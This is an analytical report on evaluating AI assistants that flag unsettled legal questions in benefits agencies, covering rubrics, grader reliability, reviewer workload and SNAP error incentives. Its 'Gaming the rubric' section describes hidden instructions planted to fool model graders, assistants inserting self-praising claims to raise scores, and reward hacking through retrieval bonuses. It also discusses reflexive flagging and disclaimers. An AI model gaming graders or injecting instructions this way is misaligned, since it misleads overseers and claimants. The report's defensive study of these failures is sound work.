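A test therefore needs more open questions than an office would normally see, or it will barely measure the assistant's skill at recognizing them. But training on an equal mix of open and settled questions may teach a model to flag everything, because that earns the best score until the model can tell them apart. Whatever the mix, the average score can hide a serious weakness, so an agency should also ask for the assistant's accuracy on settled questions, the share of open questions it flags, and the share of settled ones it flags needlessly.

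### Four replies to the packer's caseworker

The flat denial, the grounded flag and the reflexive punt from the opening example are easy to tell apart. A fourth reply is harder to grade because it imitates a good flag:

> This claim raises an unsettled question about good cause. Panels A and B have taken different approaches, and the outcome may depend on which applies. Counsel, the appeal board or a supervisor should review the file before any decision.

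| Criterion | Flat denial | Grounded flag | Reflexive punt | Imitation flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the open question | No | Yes | No | Too broad |
| Cites conflicting authorities | No | Yes | No | Doesn't give either holding |
| Shows that the outcome depends on it | No | Yes | No | Only asserts it |
| Names the right decision-maker | No | Yes | Vaguely | Lists three, one of them wrong |
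| Deals with the settled parts | No | Yes | No | No |
| Gives a marked provisional view | No | Yes | No | No |
| **Score if the question is open** | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score if the full board has adopted Panel A's reading** | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| **Score if the full board has adopted Panel B's reading** | +1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

In a real office, the grounded flag would also need the reference numbers of the panels' rulings, which the invented example leaves out. The imitation mentions both panels and sounds well informed, but it scores the same as the punt because it meets none of the four conditions. The answer "She probably does not qualify, but this is not legal advice" would score −1 on the open question because its caveat doesn't mention the conflict.

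The zeros for the grounded flag are debatable. If the full board has ruled, the sentence "a search found no ruling by the full board" reflects a poor search at best. An agency might reasonably deduct points for the flag if the ruling was among the assistant's documents, and leave the score at zero if it wasn't.

### Labelling the test questions

The scores are useful only if questions are correctly labeled as settled or open. The most direct way to label a question is to ask a panel of lawyers. Each lawyer receives the facts and all the sources, decides the case alone, and cites any binding authority that settles it. The lawyers then read each other's authorities. If one lawyer found a full-board ruling that the others missed, the question is settled and the disagreement came from poor research. If they still disagree after reading everything, the question is open.

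Agreement on the result is weaker evidence that a question is settled. If lawyers working alone chose Panel A's reading 80 percent of the time, five of them would all give the same answer in about a third of trials, even though the question is open. The lawyers should therefore have to name the authority that settles the point. Disagreement among models, which He and colleagues measured with entropy, is an easy way to find questions for the panel, but it shouldn't decide the label.

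Questions that a court or board later resolved are another source of labels. If the full board rules on the packer's question next March, the question is open in a test that contains only sources from before March and settled once the ruling is added. Lawyers still have to confirm that no earlier ruling was binding. The main danger is that a model trained after March has learned the ruling from its training data. A developer can check for this by asking the question without any documents, and can favor rulings issued after the model's training data ends. The test may also be too easy, because a question that reaches a full board has probably attracted more written argument than most.

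The eventual ruling shouldn't change the score for a provisional view in a single case, since a well-argued view can lose. But the rulings in a hundred cases would show whether the readings an assistant called stronger usually won. Panels of lawyers and invented cases can't provide that evidence.

Matched pairs give the developer the most control. Both versions of a case have the same facts and the same two conflicting panel rulings, but the settled version adds a full-board ruling that chooses between them. Afane and colleagues built similar contrasts with missing facts, for instance by leaving out one of the five statutory requirements in a case about drug use at work.

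The assistant passes a pair only if it flags the open version and correctly answers the settled one. An assistant that always answers or always flags therefore passes no pairs. A model could still learn to treat any full-board document as a sign that the question is settled, so some open versions should include a full-board ruling on a different point, or one that a court has since overturned. Both versions should also have the same number of documents.

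### What published rubrics reward

Several published rubrics already award points for handling uncertainty, though often for uncertainty about facts. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), lawyers wrote 9,092 criteria for 500 legal tasks. Its uncertainty category covers stating assumptions, asking about the facts, and explaining how the law applies to different sets of facts. The packer's facts are not in doubt, so a flag about the conflict between the panels doesn't clearly qualify. A separate disclosure category gives credit for flagging limitations and adding disclaimers where necessary. Among the leading models tested, GPT-5 scored highest on handling uncertainty and Grok 4 Fast led by a large margin on disclosure, so the two skills seem distinct. An agency that treated frequent disclaimers as a sign of careful judgment could pick the wrong model.

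A Stanford Law School list of criteria for answers to the public's legal questions rewards referrals to legal services, advice to consult a lawyer, and a warning that the answer may contain mistakes. An answer that reflexively refers the person to a lawyer could earn some of that credit. It would fail the requirement that answers not be too generic, but the list has no criterion for showing that the law is unsettled.

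The Thai Bar Council's marking rules penalize departures from the official answer more heavily. *NitiBench+* (2026) explains that an answer with a different conclusion earns at most 4 points out of 10, however good its reasoning. If the official answer followed Panel B, a grounded flag could earn at most 4, while a well-reasoned denial could earn 10. The rules do discourage lucky guesses, because a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning earns at most 1.

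*LexRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) is probably the closest legal match, with 12,337 criteria for 649 questions about Chinese law. The standards that guided the criteria treat legal uncertainty and missing context as separate situations. But only about 4 percent of the criteria belong to the dimension that covers overconfident, unsafe or unlawful advice. Kimi K2.6 came first overall with 75 percent but scored only 43 percent on that dimension. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came sixth overall and scored 73 percent on it.

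One sample criterion gives credit for noting that the parties should verify the analysis against complete records, a statement a model could add to every reply.

The project's quality control could also cause problems if a developer copied it for open questions. Chen and colleagues treated a question as suspect if a large, a medium and a small model scored in the wrong order, and they dropped questions that still failed to separate good replies from bad ones after revision. That makes sense for testing legal knowledge, but if larger models are no better at abstaining, as *AbstentionBench* found, a good open question could look defective.

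HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, labels some questions by whether their uncertainty comes from missing information or from real medical ambiguity. It also has criteria about referral to care. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI summaries of medical information, used these rubrics and ran one analysis without the referral criteria. A legal test could do the same to check whether an assistant's good score depends on its referrals.

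Rubrics can also serve as training rewards, and the bank's customer support project shows that short checks can work. Stoianov and colleagues had quality assessors comment on 674 of the agent's answers and turned the comments into 14 yes-or-no checks for recurring errors, such as confusing the inviter with the invited friend. They kept the ten that the agent failed often, and more often than human operators did. They then replaced a general score for following the rules with these ten checks and a penalty for not addressing what the customer wanted. The share of flawed answers fell from 12.3 to 8.1 percent, and the agent answered more questions. None of the reported checks concerned a needless or missed referral, so the result supports the method but doesn't show that it works for referrals.

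### How reliable the graders are

Most of these projects use a model to grade because lawyers are expensive. Chen and colleagues spent about $154,000 on reference answers and rubrics for 872 questions, or roughly $177 per question, before any grading.

On simple yes-or-no criteria, model graders agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In *PRBench*, kappa was 0.60 between the chosen grader and the experts, and 0.59 among the experts. Chen and colleagues found a kappa of 0.59 between their model grader and legal experts, with the same verdict on 79 percent of criteria.

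A grader that is right 79 percent of the time on each condition may not be accurate enough for a rubric with four conditions. If its errors were independent, it would pass a genuine grounded flag only 39 percent of the time. The flag would average 0.39 points on an open question, and the threshold for flagging would rise from 29 to about 37 percent. Software can check citations and the decision-maker almost without error, which would leave the harder judgments to a lawyer or to a majority of several gradings. Software should also add up the points, because models sometimes get the total wrong.

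When a model grader disagrees with human reviewers, the reviewers are sometimes wrong. Stoianov and colleagues compared their judge with human reviewers on 1,025 answers and found low agreement, with a kappa of only 0.38. They examined all 291 disagreements and found 40 in which the judge had noticed missing information that the reviewers overlooked. In another 70, the reviewers had reported an error because their software garbled currency symbols. Correcting for these cases raised the kappa to 0.62.

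Written criteria make graders more consistent. On a German mock exam that Nagl cites, the spread between graders' marks was 5.25 points on an 18-point scale without a scoring scheme and 2.94 with one. *JudgmentBench*, also in Nagl's review, provides the most troubling evidence against rubrics. Practising attorneys graded legal work that a model had produced at three levels of quality. When they compared two answers directly, their rankings matched the intended order almost perfectly, but their rubric scores barely reflected it.

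The three levels in that study differed in every respect, which favours judging by overall impression. A grounded flag differs from a fluent imitation in a few specific respects, and a rubric can direct raters' attention to them. Direct comparison would also let raters' dislike of doubt affect the scores again. As a compromise, graders could compare two replies using the rubric. On US law exams, a model that did this agreed with professors about as well as one that scored each answer separately.

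### Gaming the rubric

Training against a fixed grader tends to expose the grader's weaknesses. Nagl cites tests in which people hid instructions to the grader inside an answer, and these attacks succeeded against rubric-based graders 56.9 percent of the time. An assistant might learn to write "this reply cites all conflicting authorities" because the sentence raises its score. A claimant's letter could also contain instructions to the grader, and the assistant might quote them. Developers can test for this by planting instructions in bad replies and checking whether the scores rise.

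Rewarding good working habits can also make answers worse. Early versions of the bank's agent had nearly stopped searching the company's documents, so the team added a bonus for retrieving the relevant sections. The share of flawed answers fell from 32.5 to 26.7 percent, but it rose to 30.7 percent when the team doubled the bonus. The team suggests that the larger bonus let the agent reach the maximum score with weaker answers. A legal rubric that gives many points for the number of authorities cited could have the same effect, which is another reason to award points only when there is a real conflict and to give no extra points for additional citations.

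The choice of grader also affects the results. Stoianov and colleagues had four models judge the same two agents. All four ranked the agents in the same order, but the share of the better agent's answers they judged flawed ranged from 1.5 to 9.5 percent. Whether that agent met a contract limit of 5 percent bad flags would therefore depend on which model judged it. Nagl's earlier work found that prompts optimised against a strict judge became fitted to that judge's habits. A developer should keep a different grader, and some questions with known scores, out of training.

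The settled question in a matched pair is a further safeguard against fake flags. Even if a grader is fooled, a fake flag can't earn more than zero on a question that the full board has answered.

### When lawyers disagree about what is settled

Many lawyers would object that they can't agree on which questions are open. One might argue that Panel A's recent rulings have effectively settled the conflict, and another that it is still unresolved. If the label is a matter of opinion, the assistant will learn the labelers' opinions.

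Experts disagree about legal work. In a 1968 study, 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's grades had a reliability of only 0.58, where 1 is perfect, but the average of all 17 reached 0.96. The standard formula for averaging independent judgments would put a panel of five at about 0.87. The same reasoning supports using a panel rather than one lawyer to label open questions, although that task differs from grading essays.

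Labellers would probably also agree more often if the question were "Does any ruling that binds this office decide the point?" rather than "Is the law unsettled?" In a Thai study that Nagl reviews, agreement among three bar examiners was 0.36 overall on a scale where 1 is perfect, but 0.75 where the marking rules were explicit. Replacing the lawyers with models would not solve the problem. Where the Thai rules did not cover a point, 22 of 26 AI judges gave scores in or near the majority view, and none reproduced the defensible minority view.

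Lawyers may also find it easier to agree on how a reply should treat an open question than on how to resolve it. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) measured how often physicians split over whether a reply met a criterion. They split in 28.0 percent of cases where the question lacked information, but in only 13.4 percent of cases with real medical ambiguity, almost the same as the 13.2 percent for questions with no uncertainty. So replies were not noticeably harder to grade when there was no clear medical answer. However, most cases had only two graders, and the labels came from physicians who had already agreed on which questions were ambiguous, which lawyers can't do, according to the objection.

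Panel members will still disagree about some labels, and the scoring can reflect this. If a fifth of the panel thinks a question is open, the developer can average each reply's scores under the two labels, weighted by the share of the panel that chose each label. A grounded flag then scores 0.2, and the answer that the other lawyers consider correct scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If a third think the question is open, both replies score about 0.33, so the question doesn't affect which reply training favours. If half do, the flag scores 0.5 and the answer scores 0. That seems right, because a caseworker would want to know that half of a panel of lawyers, with every source in front of them, doubted that the law was settled.

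## After the flag: reviewer capacity and agency scorecards

A good rubric can produce an assistant that flags the right questions, but a flag is useful only if someone with authority has time to answer it. The workload depends heavily on how rare open questions are. Suppose a benefits office handles 10,000 cases a week and 2 percent of them raise an open legal question. The assistant flags 90 percent of those cases and 5 percent of the rest. (These values and the staffing figures below are illustrative.)

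1. Of the 200 cases with an open question, the assistant flags 180 and misses 20.
2. Of the other 9,800 cases, it flags 490.
3. Counsel receives 670 flags, of which only 180, or 27 percent, are warranted.

The same assistant would look much better on a test in which 20 percent of the questions are open, because 82 percent of its flags would be warranted. An agency therefore has to recalculate this percentage for its own mix of cases before it decides how many reviewers it needs.

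| Change to the example | Flags per week | Share warranted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 670 | 27% |
| The assistant catches every open question | 690 | 29% |
| It wrongly flags 2% of other cases | 376 | 48% |
| It wrongly flags 1% of other cases | 278 | 65% |
| Open questions make up 5% of cases | 925 | 49% |

If each flag takes a lawyer half an hour, a week's 670 flags take 335 hours. Three lawyers have about 120 hours a week, enough for 240 flags, so the queue grows by 430 a week. To keep up, they would have to spend less than 11 minutes on each flag. The cost model used a fixed cost for each escalation, but in an overloaded office every extra flag also delays the others.

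### One ruling for many cases

Counsel can save most of this time by answering each legal question once instead of once per file. Suppose the 180 warranted flags raise 12 distinct questions, and the 490 needless ones raise 70 that the law already settles. Counsel then answers 82 questions instead of reading 670 files. At four hours for an open question and half an hour for a settled one, the work takes 48 + 35 = 83 hours, which three lawyers can manage. Later weeks should be lighter, because only new questions need an answer.

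Grouping could work like this:

1. The assistant states the disputed point as a question that a ruling could answer yes or no.
2. Software compares it with a register of earlier questions and suggests a match.
3. A lawyer confirms that the new case raises the same question and that no fact sets it apart.
4. Counsel issues an interim instruction for the whole group or asks the full board to rule.
5. The office applies the answer to every case in the group, including any closed cases that it may lawfully reopen, and adds it to the assistant's documents.

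Skipping step 3 would save some time but risk repeating one error across many wrongly grouped claims. For example, a worker whose employer moved her to nights may need a different answer from one who asked for nights. The ruling must also have legal effect beyond a single case, unlike IRS technical advice.

Grouping can also help staff find missed escalations, because once a question is on the register, they can search the closed files for it. This works well if the assistant misses cases at random. But if its search never returns Panel A's rulings, it will probably miss every claim like the packer's, and the question will never reach the register.

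### What human review adds

Even a manageable queue doesn't help if the reviewers simply agree with the assistant. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people generally can't provide the oversight they call for, and that the policies therefore lend legitimacy to faulty tools. If he is right, the packer might wait weeks for a busy lawyer to approve the assistant's provisional view.

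Several experiments support him. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes one in which an algorithm's score did not make participants' decisions more accurate, because they anchored on the number. It also cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI system's wrong answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra effort. Counsel may face the same temptation if approving the provisional view takes one click and rejecting it takes a written explanation.

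Legal tools may invite particular trust. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) analyses the hazards of Avola, a decision-support tool for caseworkers, who formally have the final say. It suggests that caseworkers may rely on Avola too much because it seems simply to apply the law. Their review could then fail as a safeguard, but the paper does not measure how often this happens.

An assistant that flags some cases may also make people less careful with the others. In the example, 9,330 cases are unflagged, and only 20 of them involve an open legal question. A caseworker who stops looking for legal conflicts in those files will be right about nearly all of them but will miss all 20.

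The evidence is less discouraging for experts doing their own work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output, and four that did not. Many of the nine used online crowd workers with no stake in the task. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts performed a realistic task from their own field. The survey suggests that participants in the other studies had no incentive to review the recommendations properly. That explanation is plausible, but the studies are few, and expertise and incentives varied together, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

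Real offices have produced mixed results too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study which found that Kentucky judges adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back to their old habits. The judges evidently did not defer to the tool permanently, but this does not show that they caught its errors. In the UK asylum pilot, specialists assigned to check the summaries did catch errors. The Philadelphia authorizer, whose office depended on completed claims, approved hundreds without opening a document.

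According to FedScoop, Representative Nikki Budzinski told a House hearing that VA had lost 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025 and that this made it harder to keep a person involved in decisions. She said examiners felt like unpaid software testers because automated tools often gave them incorrect information.

A grounded flag may reduce the bias, since it gives counsel two readings instead of one recommendation. Nobody appears to have tested this, but an agency could do so by taking old cases, randomly varying which reading the provisional view favours, and having counsel rule on both versions. If counsel chose Panel A's reading 70 percent of the time when the assistant favoured it and 30 percent when it didn't, the assistant's view would have far too much influence. Asking counsel to record a view before seeing the assistant's might reduce that influence.

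### An accuracy target in food assistance

Reviewers might have more reason to check carefully if the agency's target measured errors instead of closed cases. The United States is testing a version of this idea in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helped 42.4 million people buy food in fiscal year 2025. States decide who qualifies, and until now the federal government has paid for all benefits. Under a 2025 law, states with a payment error rate of at least 6 percent will have to pay 5, 10 or 15 percent of the cost, in most cases from as early as October 2027. The national rate for fiscal year 2025 was 10.62 percent (US Department of Agriculture, 2026). Arizona could owe $293 million a year if it has to pay 15 percent.

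The rate is a fraction:

R = total payment errors / total benefits paid

Overpayments and underpayments both count as errors, but an error of $58 or less a month doesn't count if the household is eligible.

Several states have turned to AI to lower their error rates. In *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, Blake cites Proof News reporting that Nevada spent about $1 million and West Virginia nearly $900,000 on the same software, which scores cases by their risk of error. Florida's legislature approved $4 million for machine learning. Michigan's tool checks cases before the state approves them, and the ACLU of Michigan (2026) wrote that state officials appear to have acknowledged that the new law prompted it.

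A Michigan official said that the tool had reviewed 17,500 cases in three months. According to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026), he credited it with catching more than $150,000 in potential errors in about 1,500 of those reviews, but Blake's article links that sum to all 17,500. The potential errors therefore average about $100 per review by the first account and about $9 by the second. Michigan has not disclosed how often the tool wrongly flags a case, so nobody outside the agency can do the load calculation for it. The state says its eligibility specialists remain responsible for every decision.

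The payment error rate leaves out eligible households that a state wrongly refuses. *Paying for Payment Errors* (Corinth, 2026) shows that this omission doesn't always make refusal attractive. Adding a household lowers the state's rate if that household's expected error, as a share of its benefit, is below the current rate. A state therefore gains from enrolling people whose eligibility is easy to establish.

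Corinth's rule has a different implication for open legal questions. If the state pays a household that auditors later find ineligible, the whole benefit is an error. Let p be the chance that the auditors will find it eligible, and assume that the state can calculate the amount correctly. The expected error share is then 1 − p, so paying lowers the rate only if:

1 − p < R, or p > 1 − R

A state with an error rate of 10 percent can expect an approval to lower that rate only if it is more than 90 percent sure that the household qualifies. At 89 percent, refusing is better for the state's rate, although the household is very probably entitled to the money. This accuracy target can therefore favour refusal whenever eligibility is in real doubt, whereas a throughput target rewards any decision that closes the file.

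The formula has other odd effects. If a household is due $300, overpaying by $100 gives an error rate of 25 percent on that case (100/400), while underpaying by $100 gives 50 percent (100/200). An overpayment of up to $58 is slightly better for the state than the exact amount, because it increases the total paid without counting as an error. States with rates above 13.33 percent also get a delay before they have to pay, so for a while they may do better if their rates stay high.

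These incentives have not yet produced a clear national effect. The number of households receiving SNAP fell by 9.9 percent between June 2025 and April 2026, and the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2026), a research and advocacy group, claims that some states cut errors partly by making benefits harder to get. Corinth compared states by their error rates in fiscal year 2024. The number of households fell by an average of 10.3 percent in states with the strongest incentive to reduce errors, 7.0 percent in states with error rates already below 6 percent, and 7.2 percent in states with error rates above 13.33 percent. The differences were not statistically significant, and they shrank without Arizona, where the number fell by half. The comparison can't detect an effect common to all states, and the same law tightened work requirements, so it doesn't rule out the penalty as a cause of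 the decline.

SNAP provides stronger evidence that agencies manipulate accuracy measures. States review a sample of their own cases, and federal staff recheck some of them. In 2015, the USDA Office of Inspector General reported that all eight states it visited had used consultants or review committees to reduce the errors they reported. According to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Payment Error Rates*, SNAP had no national error rate for fiscal year 2015 because of data problems in 42 of 53 state agencies.

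Virginia later admitted that a consultant had trained its reviewers to "use whatever means necessary" to find decisions correct. If they couldn't, they were to find a reason to drop the case from the sample. The Department of Justice's *Virginia Department of Social Services Agrees to Pay $7.1 Million* reports that reviewers objected and a manager pressured them to comply. The state had received federal bonuses for three years based on these figures.

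An accuracy target is still better than a speed target in one respect, because a wrong payment may count against the office. But that advantage depends on measuring errors honestly and giving wrongful refusals equal attention. Neither target gives the packer's caseworker a reason to mention Panel A.

### What agencies could count instead

The most direct reform is AFGE's proposal that VA give deferrals the same credit as decisions, which would remove the cost model's penalty for leaving a case open. But if deferring takes ten minutes and deciding takes an hour, an employee could earn six times as much credit by deferring everything. This risk is realistic, since some Board attorneys reportedly send a case back at the first mistake. An agency should therefore credit only justified deferrals and have someone outside the team check a sample of them.

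An agency could also stop counting time towards its performance targets while counsel or the board considers an open legal question. The closest precedent is the British rule that lets officials postpone a decision during a test case, although that rule applies to the decision itself and not to a manager's target. Managers could abuse a pause by labelling old claims "legal question pending", which would shrink the reported backlog without deciding any claims. Canada's tax agency did something similar when it met its call-answering target by blocking callers. To prevent this, the agency should require a register entry and a named decision-maker for each paused claim, and keep publishing each claimant's total waiting time.

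Missed and needless escalations need separate rates, because an office can reduce either one by increasing the other. SNAP offers a partial model, because the federal government measures payment errors separately from errors in refusing, ending or suspending benefits. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* puts the second rate at 44.5 percent for fiscal year 2023. That figure includes faults such as unclear letters and late notices, and the decision itself was wrong in 17 percent of cases. State rates for the following year ranged from 7 percent in South Dakota to 82 percent in Georgia. The New Mexico Health Care Authority's *SNAP Performance Report* lists this rate next to payment accuracy and timeliness, so readers can see whether one improved while another got worse.

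However, publishing a second rate may have little effect when only the first costs money. The new SNAP cost share depends on payment errors alone. An office could also lower its missed-escalation rate by classifying fewer questions as open, so outside lawyers should decide which questions are open.

To measure missed escalations, reviewers have to read closed files for unmarked legal choices. Random sampling is inefficient because misses are rare. With 20 misses among 9,330 unflagged cases, a sample of 100 files would contain 0.2 misses on average, and reviewers would need to read about 1,400 files for a 95 percent chance of finding one. They could concentrate on cases that involve a provision on the register or on which several models disagreed. If 500 such files contained 15 of the misses, a sample of 100 would contain about three on average. Reviewers would still need a smaller random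 sample to find conflicts that nobody has noticed.

Virginia's reviewers gamed such a sample by dropping awkward cases. The USDA Office of Inspector General recommended that federal staff or a third party consider taking over the reviews if that proved cost-effective. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service also told states not to send sampled errors to a committee before reporting the results. An agency reviewing its AI assistant could adopt both safeguards and have an outside body draw the sample.

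Finally, whoever writes a flag should learn why a reviewer rejected it. At the VA, supervisors cancelled employees' deferrals without telling them. With an AI assistant, the developer may use rejections as training data, so careless rejections can do lasting damage. If overworked lawyers wrongly rejected 30 percent of the 180 warranted flags to clear their queue, they would create 54 examples a week that train the assistant not to flag. Reviewers should therefore have to cite the authority that settles the point or explain why it doesn't affect the outcome. The form also needs an option for "no time to review", and the developer should exclude those cases from training.

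### Contract terms and official guidance

Official rules generally require human oversight but don't specify what should happen to an open legal question. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget covers federal AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. It calls for testing, monitoring, staff training, human oversight and a way to appeal. At the hearing on VA's backlog, GAO's chief scientist recommended that VA use GAO's AI accountability framework.

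A July 2025 executive order requires federal agencies' contracts for language models to include a principle that the models acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. That would seem to cover legal questions on which two lines of rulings conflict. But the order mainly addresses ideological bias, and a vendor might argue that a standard caveat meets the requirement.

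These federal rules don't apply to a state benefits office like the packer's. State programmes that use federal money may have other duties. The ACLU of Michigan, for example, has asked whether the state got the required federal approval before using AI to check SNAP cases.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and override its output. These duties concern the system's design and its overseers' abilities more than how much time the overseers have. The EU has postponed the duties until December 2027 at the earliest.

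An agency can be more specific in its own contracts. It could pay a vendor the same fee for a flag that counsel upholds as for a query the assistant resolves, and require fresh tests whenever the vendor changes the model, since two models from the same company can have very different thresholds for escalating. Any limit on needless flags has to specify whether it is a percentage of the cases without an open question or of all flags. The assistant in the load calculation wrongly flags 5 percent of the cases without an open question, so it would meet a 5 percent limit on the first measure even though 73 percent of its flags were needless. The contract should limit both percentages, and missed escalations as well, or the vendor could comply by never flagging anything. The agency still has to name the office that will answer the flags and give it enough lawyers.
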